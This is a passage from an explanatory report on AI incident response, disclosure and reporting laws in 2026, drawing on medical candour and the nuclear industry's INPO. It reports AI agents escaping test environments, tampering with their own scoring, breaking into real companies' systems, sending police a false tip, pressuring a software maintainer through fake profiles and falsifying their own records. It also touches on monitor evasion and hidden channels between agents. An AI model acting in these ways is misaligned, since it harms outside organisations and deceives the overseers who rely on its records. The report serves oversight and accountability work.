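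Anthropic has some experimental evidence that the work was worthwhile. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found vulnerabilities. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This supports the reason for the freeze, but it can't show how much harm the April repairs prevented, because the researchers deliberately concentrated the bad environments. Anthropic only suspects that the repairs prevented more severe incidents.

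#### The dismissed warnings

Some flawed environments stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings about them as false positives. Anthropic has not explained why the reviewers did this. One likely reason is that many other warnings were false, since the company also says it wants to make its monitors more precise.

Anthropic's main response, stricter criteria for dismissing a warning, is a new policy and therefore a weaker action. A reviewer with many warnings to clear may apply strict criteria loosely. An intermediate action would be to have a second reviewer check a sample of dismissed warnings without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. Anthropic could also keep a flagged environment out of training by default until its owner shows that a model can't cheat in it. Either change would slow training, but the second reviewer would also measure the share of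 dismissed warnings that were correct, a figure that nobody outside the company has.

#### The pauses after July

Also in April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Among other changes, it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, a clear example of a stronger action. But Anthropic overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those on other companies' networks, and the July incidents took place on such a network.

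After finding the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI had already halted some of its training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The outside tests resumed after about a month, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026).

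The new safeguards fall at different levels:

- A classifier, a program trained to recognise escape attempts, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Software changes usually count as intermediate, but this one can act without waiting for anyone, which makes it stronger as long as it recognises the attempt.
- Outside testers must by default use a sealed network and verify it before every evaluation. The seal is a stronger action. The verification is weaker if someone has to remember it, and stronger if the test can't start without it.
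- Testers must tell the model what it may and may not touch. This resembles a reminder to staff, and it seems to fade in a similar way. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, such a reminder worked much better immediately before the action than three turns earlier.

Anthropic announced these measures within weeks of adopting them, too early to know how often the classifier misses an escape or interrupts harmless work. It had also asked outside testers to commit to the new practices, but only checks can show whether they follow them. When the company searched its recent internal evaluations, it found several badly configured test environments that models had exploited, though without compromising anything outside them. Such cases can warn of more serious failures, and the number found in the next search will be some evidence of whether the fixes worked.

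### Drills and restarting work

A drill tests the people and the alarms together. IHI counts simulation training with repeat sessions and a critique afterwards as an intermediate action, one level above ordinary training. A laboratory could run a harmless program that behaves like an escaping agent at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long the person on call takes to stop it. The first drill may well reveal an out-of-date phone number or a responder without permission to end the test. Staff should know that drills happen but not when, and the organisers must be able to tell responders immediately if a real alert arrives.

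Anthropic asks testers to run a similar exercise on the barrier itself. Before an evaluation, they instruct the model to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. They do this under close supervision, without internet access and preferably inside a second sealed environment. This exercise tests the barrier but not the staff on duty at night, so a laboratory needs both exercises.

Pausing work is easier if everyone knows what would end the pause. Anthropic set strict exit criteria for the teams it moved to security work in April, and most had met them by early summer. After July it restarted its training in stages. Most of it resumed with the new classifier. Some high-risk environments stayed off until someone had reviewed them manually, and others until a better version of the classifier was ready. Restarting in stages is more careful than restarting everything on one date, and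 it avoids keeping harmless work on hold.

A pause can also come as a surprise. Anthropic had previously said it would not need one if its safety guardrails were followed, as Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, pointed out. A laboratory should plan for one anyway and write down its restart conditions before the deadline pressure begins. For tests of AI agents, they might be:

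1. The team has identified how the agent got out and looked for other routes, including ones no agent has used.
2. Someone who did not build the repair has tried to defeat it and failed.
3. An unannounced drill has reached a person who could stop the test, within 15 minutes.
4. The head of incident response, whose own work is not on hold, has approved the restart in writing and named the date of the first follow-up check.

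OpenAI's restart on July 7, two days after its staff began investigating the outage, would probably not have met the first condition. No list can guarantee safety, and a team that must prove there are no other routes will never restart. A workable compromise is to agree in advance on a fixed amount of searching for other routes, with more for more capable models.

### Removing old rules

Each investigation tends to add rules, and hardly anyone has the job of removing them. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* describes exponential growth in the number of recommendations from local and national healthcare investigations.

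The time added by new rules is easy to overlook because each rule is small. If a laboratory runs 10,000 agent tests a year, adding a ten-minute check to each one takes about 1,700 hours, most of one person's working year. Five such checks add nearly an hour to each test, and researchers will start skipping some of them, not necessarily the least important ones first.

IHI classes removing unnecessary steps as a stronger action, alongside new equipment. A laboratory can do this routinely by giving every new rule an owner, a link to the incident that prompted it and an expiry date, perhaps a year away, when the owner has to argue for keeping it. For example, once engineers have built the launch tool that won't start on an open network, the manual check of the connection may no longer be worth the ten minutes it takes.

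A rule can look unnecessary because it is preventing incidents, and when incidents are rare, a year without one is weak evidence that the rule isn't needed. Before dropping the manual check, the owner should look at what it has caught. If it found four open connections last year and the tool would have refused to start in all four cases, the owner can probably drop the check. If it caught one that the tool would have missed, the team should repair the tool first and keep the check until it has tested the repair.

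## Telling those affected and warning other organisations

A new launch tool protects a laboratory's next test, but it doesn't help the people harmed by the last one or another laboratory whose network has the same fault. The laboratory should tell the people harmed first, because they may not know that anything has happened and may still be able to limit the damage.

### The duty of candour

In medicine, the *duty of candour* is the obligation to tell patients that their care harmed them, how it happened, and what the hospital will do about it. It became a legal duty for NHS hospitals in England in November 2014, after a public inquiry into the neglect of patients at Stafford Hospital. When an unexpected event causes a death or at least moderate harm, staff must tell the patient or family in person as soon as they reasonably can. They give a true account of what they know so far, say what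 they will look into next, apologise, and follow up in writing. The apology does not count as an admission of legal liability.

Doctors mostly agree in principle with telling patients about errors, but find it hard in practice. For *Patients' and Physicians' Attitudes Regarding the Disclosure of Medical Errors* (2003), Thomas Gallagher and colleagues held focus groups with 52 American patients and 46 doctors. Patients wanted to hear about every harmful error, why it happened, and how the hospital would stop it from happening again. Doctors tended to choose their words carefully, describing the injury without mentioning the error. A patient might hear only that there was "more bleeding than we expected".

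The hospital can be candid and still keep its reviews blameless. It can explain that two drugs came in nearly identical boxes and that a nurse picked up the wrong one, without naming or disciplining the nurse.

### The Michigan programme

American hospitals traditionally admitted little when they faced malpractice claims, and fought them. In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System instead adopted a policy of paying quickly and fairly when unreasonable care had injured someone. If the care had been reasonable, it would explain why and defend its staff. In both cases it would use what it learned to make care safer.

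When staff reported an injury or a patient complained, the health system investigated and then met the patient, often with the patient's lawyer, to go through the findings. If it was at fault, it apologised and offered compensation. Patients could still refuse the offer and sue. State law helped by requiring anyone who planned to sue to give six months' notice, which left time to investigate.

In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Allen Kachalia and colleagues used records from 1995 to 2007 to compare the years before and after the program began.

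| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs, adjusted for the number of patients, fell by about 59%. Both compensation and legal fees contributed.

This was a before-and-after study of one health system, so it can't show that disclosure caused the fall. Malpractice claims were declining across Michigan in the later years anyway, and the programme also included efforts to make care safer, which could have reduced claims without disclosure. The health system also employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could decide alone to apologise and pay. At many American hospitals, the surgeon has a separate insurer, which may disagree about whether to apologise.

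In 2018, Kachalia and colleagues compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with hospitals that hadn't. Claims and costs did not get worse at the four hospitals, and at some they improved. David Studdert and colleagues had given a good theoretical reason to expect more claims. They argued in *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* (2007) that most injured patients never sue, so a hospital that tells all of them about their injuries may well create more claims than it prevents. The evidence is good enough to answer a lawyer who predicts that disclosure will ruin a hospital, but not to promise savings, and hospitals would owe patients the truth even if telling them cost more.

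### The false police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other things, but not submitting forms. On the police department's page, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

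Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this on October 9, along with cases in which models had exploited flaws in outside software or worked around restrictions to reach data. Hoefer describes another episode, in which a model that should have filled in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website in May and August. The department processed none of them.

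Hoefer observed that the police case involves at least three different time intervals. The dates below come mainly from the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

| Event | Date | Days since the previous event | What would shorten the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the model sends the tip | July 18 | – | – |
| Detection: Anthropic finds it | September 28 | 72 | Better monitoring |
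| Notification: Anthropic tells the police | October 7 | 9 | A rule about when to call |
| Publication | October 9 | 2 | – |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Almost 90% of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so honesty could not have shortened that part. Companies that check their records carefully find problems sooner, though they then have to make awkward phone calls. A company that never checks can still truthfully report that it notified everybody within a day of detection, so anyone who judges a disclosure should ask how long detection took as well as how long notification took afterwards.

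The nine days are easier to criticise. In a note to its report, Anthropic gave October 8 as the date and explained that it told the department as soon as its technical review was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). (The company met the department on October 8, which may explain the difference.) A hospital under a duty of candour would not wait for the review. It would start with what it knew, and on September 28 Anthropic could probably have sent something like this:

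> On July 18 at 11:27 p.m., an AI model we were testing sent a false tip through your unsolved murders website. There is no witness. Please disregard the tip and tell us whether anyone acted on it. We found the tip today and are checking for others. You can reach the engineer in charge at this number at any hour, and we will write again by Friday.

The tip had gone to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, but Anthropic could not see what the department had done with it. If a detective had been looking for the witness, she would have wasted time on each of the nine days.

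#### Whether to name the organisations

Anthropic did not name the police department or any other organisation in its report. It said that names could expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems and that the organisations had asked not to be named. For the same reasons, it described each case in less detail than it otherwise would have. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

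Both reasons are good, and the second is probably better. An organisation whose website an AI model misused has done nothing wrong and should be able to decide whether to appear in the news. Philadelphia's police chose to announce the incident themselves, so CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) could name the website. The police did not say which murder the tip concerned, which may have spared a family some distress.

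Withholding an affected organisation's name can harm the people whose data it holds. In the most serious of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, a model got into a company's database and reached several hundred rows of real records. The people in those records can't protect themselves if they don't know which company it was. Only the company could tell them, and only if Anthropic gave it enough detail to identify them. A laboratory should therefore give the affected organisation a list of the records its agent reached and ask whether the organisation will notify the people in them.

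Candour also includes an apology. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), none of the AI companies whose models broke into outside systems in 2026 apologised publicly. They may have apologised in private.

### How nuclear plants warn one another

A company can usually identify the organisation harmed by an incident easily, but its reasons for telling rivals, who might use the news against it, are less obvious. American nuclear utilities have told each other about incidents for more than four decades through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they created after the accident at Three Mile Island.

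Plants report equipment failures and operators' errors to INPO. Its analysts pick out the events that could happen elsewhere, and send every plant a description and a list of recommended changes. Nobody did this with the Davis-Besse warning in 1978. For the most important notices, INPO's inspectors later check whether each plant has made the changes. The inspectors visit about every two years, in teams that include engineers on loan from other utilities, and they grade the plant. Chief executives hear the results at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know how badly it is run.

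INPO has no legal power over its members, but the industry's mutual insurer takes its assessments into account, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. In March 1987, the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO had been criticising the plant's management for years with little effect. In early 1988, INPO sent the owner a harsh letter about the company's senior leadership, and the chief executive and the president soon left.

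The political scientist Joseph Rees explained why nuclear utilities warned each other in his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After Three Mile Island, executives believed that one more serious accident, at any plant, could turn the public and the government against all of them. A well-run utility could lose billions of dollars of investment because of a mistake by a company it had never dealt with. So it had a selfish reason to tell that company about failures at its own plants, and to complain if the company ignored the warnings.

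Two features of the arrangement limit what AI companies can learn from it. Utilities in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost few customers by admitting a fault to one another. They were also candid with one another partly because INPO kept its reports from the public. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

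Problems can also go unnoticed despite peer pressure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. The plant's owner had belonged to INPO for more than twenty years.

### Are AI companies hostages of each other?

An accident at one AI company can affect the others if the public and lawmakers respond by restricting all of them. There was some sign of this in 2026. By September, TechSpot reported, members of Congress had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. The bill would apply to all companies, however careful they had been.

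But the company responsible for an incident still suffers much of the damage, and its rivals may benefit. A customer who loses confidence in one company's model can switch to another within a day. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its account of the attack on Hugging Face, then listed four ways its own incidents differed, most of them flattering to Anthropic. Some of these contrasts were fair at the time. A utility would have gained much less from such a list after Three Mile Island.

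AI companies also lack anything with the force of INPO's insurer or regulator. In September 2026, the heads of the leading companies signed an agreement at the White House to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to ABC News.

Anthropic, Google and Meta all bought tests from the same supplier, Irregular, and models from all three companies reached the internet and broke into outside systems during its evaluations. In both Anthropic's and Google's tests, a fictional target had the same name as a real business, and the model attacked the real one. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, and Google's happened in May. If anyone had noticed the January case and warned Irregular's other customers, Google could have checked its tests' internet connection before its own incident.

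### The disclosures of summer 2026

No rule required the companies to warn one another that summer, so the order in which they spoke is a rough test of how open companies are when disclosure is voluntary.

| Date | Who disclosed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its discovery that its own agents had carried out the attack that Hugging Face had made public |
| July 30 | Anthropic | A search of its own records, which it began because of OpenAI's disclosure |
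| August 4 | UK AI Security Institute | Its own test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
| Early August | Meta | A breach during one of Irregular's tests |
| September | Google | Questions from the *Wall Street Journal* |

Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found the first three incidents. On July 27 it notified Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusions. It couldn't reach the third at first. It published its report on July 30 and urged other laboratories to search their own records. By September 9 it had notified everyone affected, including those in the fourth incident.

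According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the worst case that the UK AI Security Institute reported involved Mythos 5 using fake online profiles to pressure a maintainer of an open-source software project. Anthropic noted that the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

Irregular told Google in late July that Gemini had got into three companies' systems. Google notified the companies but did not tell the public for almost two months. Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google has since said that the model stopped each time it identified a target as real, and that no damage was done.

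Google's position has merit, because the people with the best claim to know had been told and Anthropic's report had already warned everyone about open connections in test networks. But Google withheld a fact that other researchers needed. While the public knew only about OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, an outsider could wonder whether something about those companies' training was to blame. The similar behaviour of a fourth developer's models made that explanation less likely.

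#### What the sequence shows

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own logs, where it found incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to six months and might otherwise still be undiscovered. This is the best evidence here for openness. Detailed reports also helped Anthropic build new tests later, based on its own incidents and those other companies had disclosed, including one test modelled on part of the attack on Hugging Face. In the test that imitated Anthropic's own Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

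The sequence of disclosures is weaker evidence that companies will speak up when they could stay silent. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet once Hugging Face had the stolen credentials and had called the police. Google spoke after a newspaper approached it. Anthropic most clearly volunteered, since the organisations it reached had noticed nothing, but it disclosed nine days after a rival had taken the worst of the publicity, which made disclosure easier.

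Outsiders also cannot tell how many companies searched. A company that has announced nothing may have looked and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never looked. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He called Anthropic's October disclosure encouraging but said it underscored the need for independent verification.

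Anthropic's openness also brought it more questions. Members of Congress wrote to it on August 10. In a follow-up published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they pointed out that OpenAI had quarantined its research model and held back its largest planned training run, and asked whether Anthropic would do the same. Such questions are useful to the public, and they make each company's disclosure a standard for the next. Nobody could ask Google such questions until September. If lawmakers and journalists question only the companies that come forward, they teach other companies to delay disclosure.

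### Public incident databases

A researcher who wants to know how often AI systems fail can consult a public database. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which aims to index the history of harms and near harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event under a numbered incident. By September 2026 the numbers had reached 1697. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that instead uses software to scan news articles from around the world and sort those that seem to describe AI incidents or hazards.

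Both depend heavily on the press. Of five incidents on the AI Incident Database's front page that September, four were based on news stories and the fifth on a prosecutor's press release. One news story, from 2022, was about a Kansas police lieutenant who tracked his estranged wife with a licence-plate reader. Another incident involved an AI note-taker that added false information to an Australian patient's medical record. A hospital that plans to buy an AI note-taker should read about that incident, but these real harms are very different from near misses in a laboratory's test network.

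Journalists learn about a failure when a victim complains, a court hears a case, a company makes an announcement or an insider talks. They rarely learn that a firewall has prevented harm. A database built from news reports will therefore contain few near misses, and its yearly count may rise because editors have become more interested in AI. Google's incidents in May could not have appeared in such a database until September.

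Mistakes in a database's sources also end up in the database. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that the models did not "escape" their test environment, because a misunderstanding had left it connected to the internet. A careful editor would update the database entry after such a correction, but a program that had already filed the first version under "escape" might not.

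Laboratories could make the databases more useful by submitting their own incidents, with the three dates, the contributing factors and a link to the full report. This would take an hour, and researchers could then compare cases without reconstructing them from news reports.

### What a report can give away

A good report explains how something went wrong, which is also what an attacker wants to know. Software engineers have dealt with this problem for decades through *coordinated disclosure*. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes the details once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. Google's security researchers made 90 days a common limit. Without a deadline, some makers would leave the flaw unfixed and ask for silence indefinitely.

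The risk of publishing depends on the details. A working attack on unpatched software should stay private. Disclosing that a test network was open to the internet barely helps attackers, and Anthropic's models had mostly used basic techniques that any attacker already knows, such as guessing weak passwords. A description of what a monitor fails to catch is somewhere in between. It could help people evade the monitor, and if it is posted online, it could also end up in the training data of the models that the monitor watches. Developers can mark such documents with a unique string of characters and agree to filter them out of training data, but this works only if everyone does it.

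Reports can also help rivals move faster, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment of its research. This concern is legitimate when a report describes a better training method, but much less convincing when it describes a failure. Other laboratories don't need to see the reward code or the related data to learn that a reward for honesty taught a model to write excessive disclaimers.

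Companies can cite "security" or "competition" to leave out details that would embarrass them. One way to check is to ask whether the company would remove the same detail from a story that made it look good. Companies often publish the techniques behind their successes in some depth.

### Graded disclosure

Most of these conflicts arise because people treat disclosure as a choice between publishing everything and saying nothing. Under *graded disclosure*, the laboratory gives each audience the information it needs, starting with the people who need it soonest.

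| Audience | What they receive | When | What the laboratory leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and organisations affected | Everything about their own case, including the times, the records or systems reached, the relevant logs and a named contact | A first call within a day of detection, then regular updates | Other victims' details |
| Investigators | All the logs, the model, and access to staff | From the first day | Nothing relevant, though they agree to keep it secure |
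| Other laboratories, test suppliers and makers of affected software | The technical fault, how to check for it, how the model behaved, and which fixes worked or failed | Within a week, or at once if others may be running the same set-up | Victims' names, training methods, and flaws in other people's software, except to its maker |
| The public | What happened, the dates of occurrence, detection and notification, the harm, the repairs, and a list of what is missing and why | Within a month | Names of organisations that object, and details that would help an attacker |

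(The times are suggestions. Some laws set shorter ones.)

Anthropic came fairly close to this after its July incidents. It told the affected organisations three days after finding the last of the three. It gave the team behind the public software repository technical details that could help them identify the model's activity. It gave METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who were free to share confidential information. It published a written account and later one transcript, from the Mythos 5 incident, so that other researchers could check its analysis. It kept the other transcripts private to protect the organisations in them.

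The message to other laboratories can be short. "Check whether your test networks can reach the internet, especially if an outside company built them" would have been enough. Anthropic could have sent it on 24 July, before it knew its models' reasoning or which customers' data they had reached. An industry body could pass on such messages without naming the source, much as INPO does among nuclear plants. A university group without access to one can email the maintainers of the software it used and post a note beside its code.

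If an agent breaks into a company's database, the company may ask the laboratory to publish nothing. The laboratory should agree to leave out the company's name and any identifying details, but should still publish a summary, because other people have an interest in knowing that such break-ins happen. It can show the company a draft and give it a few days to object to particular details.

The laboratory should set a date to review whatever it leaves out, because the reason for secrecy may be gone once the maker has fixed the flaw or the company has replaced the model. A named person should check whether it is and, if so, publish the rest.

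## Reporting duties and legal protection

Laboratories that disclose incidents voluntarily can stop doing so, so governments have begun to require some reports by law. Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had such rules for general-purpose AI. By December 2026, California had a reporting duty in force, New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, and the White House was demanding immediate disclosure. But the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public documents and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

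### Who must report what

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | White House demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes, and enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | From the start of 2027 | Since October 9, 2026, but not a statute |
| Who reports | Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | All AI companies |
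| Trigger | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to property | A "critical safety incident" | The same as California's | Any incident involving a company's models |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Immediately |
| Do near misses count? | No | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer | As in California | Not mentioned |
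| Who sees the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office, DIGIT | The White House's Super Intelligence Force; officials are still designing the process |

The reporting duty in the EU column comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, but the deadlines in days come from the code of practice, which companies can sign as one way to show they comply. The code allows 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm.

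Article 73 of the same act places a separate reporting duty on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It has applied since August 2, 2026. But *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then.

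The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

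*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks before writing stricter rules, an aim that most safety regulators don't share. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the state checks what they say. This plan depends on the state receiving informative reports, which the paper lists among the things California still has to ensure.

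New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticised the New York law for defining its scope by the money and computing power used to train a model. A cheap model can also do damage if it runs as an agent with access to a computer. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't see what happens on other people's machines, so it has nothing to report.

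The federal demand is the broadest and vaguest of the four. After Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force announced that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional". The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) pointed out. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no federal statute clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out.

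It is also unclear who in Washington would read the reports. The federal centre that tests advanced AI, CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office as well, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Technical details that a company sends to the centre might therefore reach political staff.

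### Would the laws have caught the Hugging Face attack?

The attack on Hugging Face was probably the best-known AI safety incident of the year. A reporting law that doesn't cover it will miss most of the cases researchers want to learn from.

California officials said that the attack did not meet the state's threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had gone through the definition shortly after the attack and reached a similar though more tentative view. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

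- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or copies or changes them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

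Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might well meet the condition about the test, because OpenAI had set out to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to see whether its agents would attack a real company. Deception was harder to judge in July, but the outside investigators later found that some agents had falsified their own records, which makes deception easier to argue. The last condition was the hardest to meet, because one break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties.

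A company has to answer all of these questions before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena objected that this gets the order wrong, because reports are meant to provide the information needed to answer those questions. They would rather require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose a security failure.

California might not have learned much even from a reportable incident, because the state laws require little more than the date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena listed what an official would want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what would have to change before it restarted the tests. An answer about earlier incidents would have included the events of May and June at OpenAI.

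OpenAI notified EU authorities, but the AI Office judged the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and asked both companies for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify anyone (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which concerns deaths, infrastructure, fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was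 reportable but future ones may not be.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questioned whether the act covers models that escape during testing. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some of OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a model the company had not released. It would be easier to argue that the act does not cover an incident involving only the unreleased model, even though laboratories tend to test such models with the fewest safeguards.

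### What investors learn

Publicly traded companies must also tell investors about events that could affect the value of their shares. This requirement has produced very little information about AI failures. Researchers who compared 307 AI incidents with companies' securities filings in 2026 could identify only 4 (about 1.3%) in the filings.

The companies did not necessarily break the law in the other 303 cases, because an incident can teach researchers something and still be trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The American rule on cybersecurity gives a company four business days to disclose an attack once it decides that the attack is material. But that rule also concerns harm to the company's own systems and data, and was not written for cases where the company's software attacks somebody else. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, so more of the industry will now owe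 these disclosures, but they are unlikely to replace a safety report.

### The ten federal practices

The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16, 2026, contains ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what the agencies ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Give agents only the access they need; tell them what is in scope; run drills; open a channel for reports from outsiders |
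| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Look for hidden channels between agents; don't rely only on other AI systems as monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence. 6. Stopping the activity | Keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed; reconstruct what the agents did |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before work resumes | Have executives decide on a restart after hearing the risks |
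| Report | 8. Affected parties. 9. Government. 10. The public | Share near misses with the agencies as well as incidents |

The warning about monitors goes against common practice. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reported that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

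The guidance covers far more than the state laws, because an event can count as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer notes that the guidance also distinguishes an agent that someone tricked into misbehaving from one that crossed the boundary unprompted. A company that mixed the two in its records would have trouble telling whether its training or its defences against attackers needed work.

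Companies have handled practices 8 and 9 badly. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised publicly and accepted that it should have shared early findings before its investigation finished. With a list of government contacts prepared in advance, it would not have needed to use the public inbox.

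### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, used the Hugging Face attack to identify gaps in the American state laws and the EU's rules. In September 2026 it recommended that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses;
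4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours, so that companies report early and candidly;
7. require companies to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would close the gap that matters most for the incidents of 2026, nearly all of which happened in tests. The fourth comes directly from the attack, when Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents had broken in and OpenAI did not know they were its own.

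The first recommendation is hard to carry out because there may be too many incidents to report each one in full. CyberScoop reported that researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. If each one required a full report within 72 hours, engineers would spend their time on forms, and officials would read few of them. Arnold and Llerena suggest slower, periodic reporting for events that need no emergency response, and would let companies combine reports and remove names. A laboratory could send a monthly table of its near misses and file 72-hour reports only for the serious ones.

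They would also set a minimum standard for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by looking less carefully.

### Why a candid report is dangerous to its author

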